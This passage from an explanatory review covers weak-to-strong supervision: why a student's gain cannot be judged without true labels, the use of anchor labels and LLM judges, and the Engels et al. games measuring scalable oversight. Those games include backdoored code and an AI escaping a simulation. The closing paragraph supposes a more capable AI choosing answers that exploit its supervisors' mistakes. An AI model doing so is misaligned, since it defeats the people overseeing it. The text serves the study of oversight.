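A developer who uses weak labels because true ones are unavailable also has trouble telling whether the student improved. Li and Cai prove this with two worlds that look identical to anyone with only unlabelled data. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1. In both worlds, the teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

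| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

Two possible worlds can have the same inputs, labels and trained student, even though the student dropped a useful part of the labels in one and a mistake in the other. Without true labels, any procedure for judging whether the student improved on its labels, even a randomized one, will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of these worlds.

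Both models in this example do worse than always predicting zero, but the same ambiguity arises with good teachers. In the running example, the student that has only A drops the 0.3B term from its labels, which makes its error 0.09 lower than the teacher's when the target is A. If the target were 0.954A + 0.3B, the student's error would be 0.093, which is 0.09 higher than the teacher's 0.003.

Rearranging the first step in the proof of the misfit theorem, with t for the teacher's predictions and s for the student's, gives

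gain = M − 2E[(f\* − s)(t − s)].

A developer can measure the misfit M without ground-truth labels. The other term measures how far the part of the teacher's labels that the student rejected points towards the target. Because it depends on the target, the developer can't determine it from unlabelled data, however much they collect.

Comparing several supervisors does not solve the problem either, because their disagreements reveal only the parts of their errors that they do not all share. Li and Cai show that adding some function to the target and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. Raters who all agree may therefore all be wrong, and the shared mistake can also change which supervisor is best to learn from.

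### What anchor labels add

A developer can estimate the missing term from a small set of true labels, called anchor labels. For each anchor, the developer subtracts the student's prediction from both the true label and the teacher's prediction, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all the anchors. In Li and Cai's example, one noiseless anchor label is enough to identify which world is real.

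When the anchor labels are noisy, the number needed is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to the square of the gain. In the running example, the gain and the misfit are both 0.09. If the anchor labels have a noise variance of 1, about 120 of them give the right sign for the gain with 95% probability. With the same misfit and a gain a tenth as large, about 12,000 would be needed. The student's size does not affect this number, so checking a large model need not take more labels than checking a small one.

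Checking many supervisors at once can require more anchors, depending on how different the supervisors are. In Li and Cai's simulations, 100 to 110 anchors were enough for any number of duplicate supervisors from 2 to 256. For unrelated supervisors, the number of anchors needed rose from 175 to 749.

For classification, a developer comparing a student's accuracy with its teacher's can save labels by checking only the questions on which the two disagree, since the others contribute nothing to the difference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) studies the related problem of deciding whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one by more than a tolerance ε. If the two versions disagree on a share ρ of questions, the number of labels needed grows as (ρ/ε)², and no procedure can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Labelling questions at random takes about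 1/ρ times as many labels, or ten times as many when the versions disagree on 10% of questions. In Balachandran's experiments, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.

This saving is less useful when a student knows more than its supervisors, because the questions they disagree on are likely to be the ones people find hardest to judge. The guarantee also requires answers that can be scored as right or wrong, which excludes most open-ended writing.

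Random anchors are poor at detecting rare failures. A random sample of 1,000 anchors has a 37% chance of including nothing from a group that makes up 0.1% of inputs. Li and Cai construct cases in which the important part of the target lies in increasingly rare groups. As the groups get rarer, all the average quantities stay the same, but random anchors go from nearly sufficient to missing most of the important part. A developer who knows which groups are dangerous can sample them deliberately, but neither the weak labels nor a random sample provides that knowledge.

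### Judges no better than the model they judge

Developers often use another model as a judge to reduce the number of true labels they need to evaluate a model. The judge scores many answers, and a small set of true labels corrects for its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this saving when answers are scored as right or wrong. If the judge's scores are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed for an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy at a given precision.

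A judge's scores can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. When the judge is no better than the model, R² is at most one half. Suppose a judge and a model each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. The judge marks the model wrong on 18% of questions, but the judge is mistaken on half of those. R² is then 0.39, so 1,000 true labels combined with unlimited judgements are worth about 1,640 true labels.

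A better judge raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the highest possible multiplier is four. But Dorner and colleagues found that actual savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on a test of chatbot replies it never did.

Without true labels, scoring models by how often they agree with a judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose the judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that is right on all of those and on half of the others has an accuracy of 90% and also agrees with the judge on 90% of questions. A perfect model scores lower because it agrees with the judge on only 80%. Likewise, a student that surpasses its teacher scores lower than an exact copy of the teacher when both are tested against the teacher's labels.

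Dorner and colleagues say the limit applies equally to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they assess. It does not apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing one, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The limit concerns estimates of one model's accuracy from a random sample of true labels, so Balachandran's savings can be larger because that method estimates only the difference between two models and chooses which questions to label.

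Correcting a judge once and reusing the correction is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that comparisons between models become biased if the judge's error rates differ between those models, and that the bias grows as the judge gets closer to guessing. The increase in accepted wrong answers after RLHF is such a difference, so anchors for the teacher's answers, or for the untrained student's, may not correct the trained student's scores.

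### Weak labels with help

These results give reason for pessimism about supervising more capable systems when weak labels are the only evidence. People make some of the same mistakes, future students may easily predict those mistakes, and unlabelled data cannot show whether a student learned the correct part of the labels or the errors.

But developers seldom have only weak labels. A pretrained student may need them only to identify a task it can already do, and a few hundred true labels are often enough to show that it is more accurate than its teacher on average. The evidence therefore better supports optimism about ordinary accuracy on questions that someone can eventually check, and pessimism about rare failures and answers that nobody can check.

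True labels are easiest to get for easy questions, but training on those may not be enough to improve a model on the hardest ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before or slightly worse.

Better-informed supervisors make fewer mistakes in their labels. Methods for informing them are called scalable oversight. For example, a person might ask one model to criticise another's answer, or have two models argue opposite sides. Engels and colleagues measured how the success of such supervision changes as the gap in ability grows, using games between a supervising model and a model that tries to defeat it. They rated general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten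 to one. The table gives their estimates of the supervisor's chance of success when it is rated 400 points below its opponent.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

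The success rate for debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a model that has passed supervision goes on to supervise a stronger one. Smaller steps make each round easier, but every round has to succeed. Suppose a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and both improve at the same rate. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, one round of supervision succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two equal steps, each round succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that every round succeeds falls to 56%.

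Engels and colleagues also found that the effect of greater capability depends on the design of the task. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, greater capability helped the attacker more than the supervisor, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

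The games measure something different from training on weak labels, because the supervisor faces an opponent that is trying to win. The students in the theory copy mistakes only because the labels contain them. The opponents in the games were instructed to play that role, and the figures for nested oversight were extrapolated from straight lines fitted to single rounds. If a more capable system did work against its supervisors, it could choose answers that exploit their mistakes, and error rates measured on ordinary answers would no longer apply.
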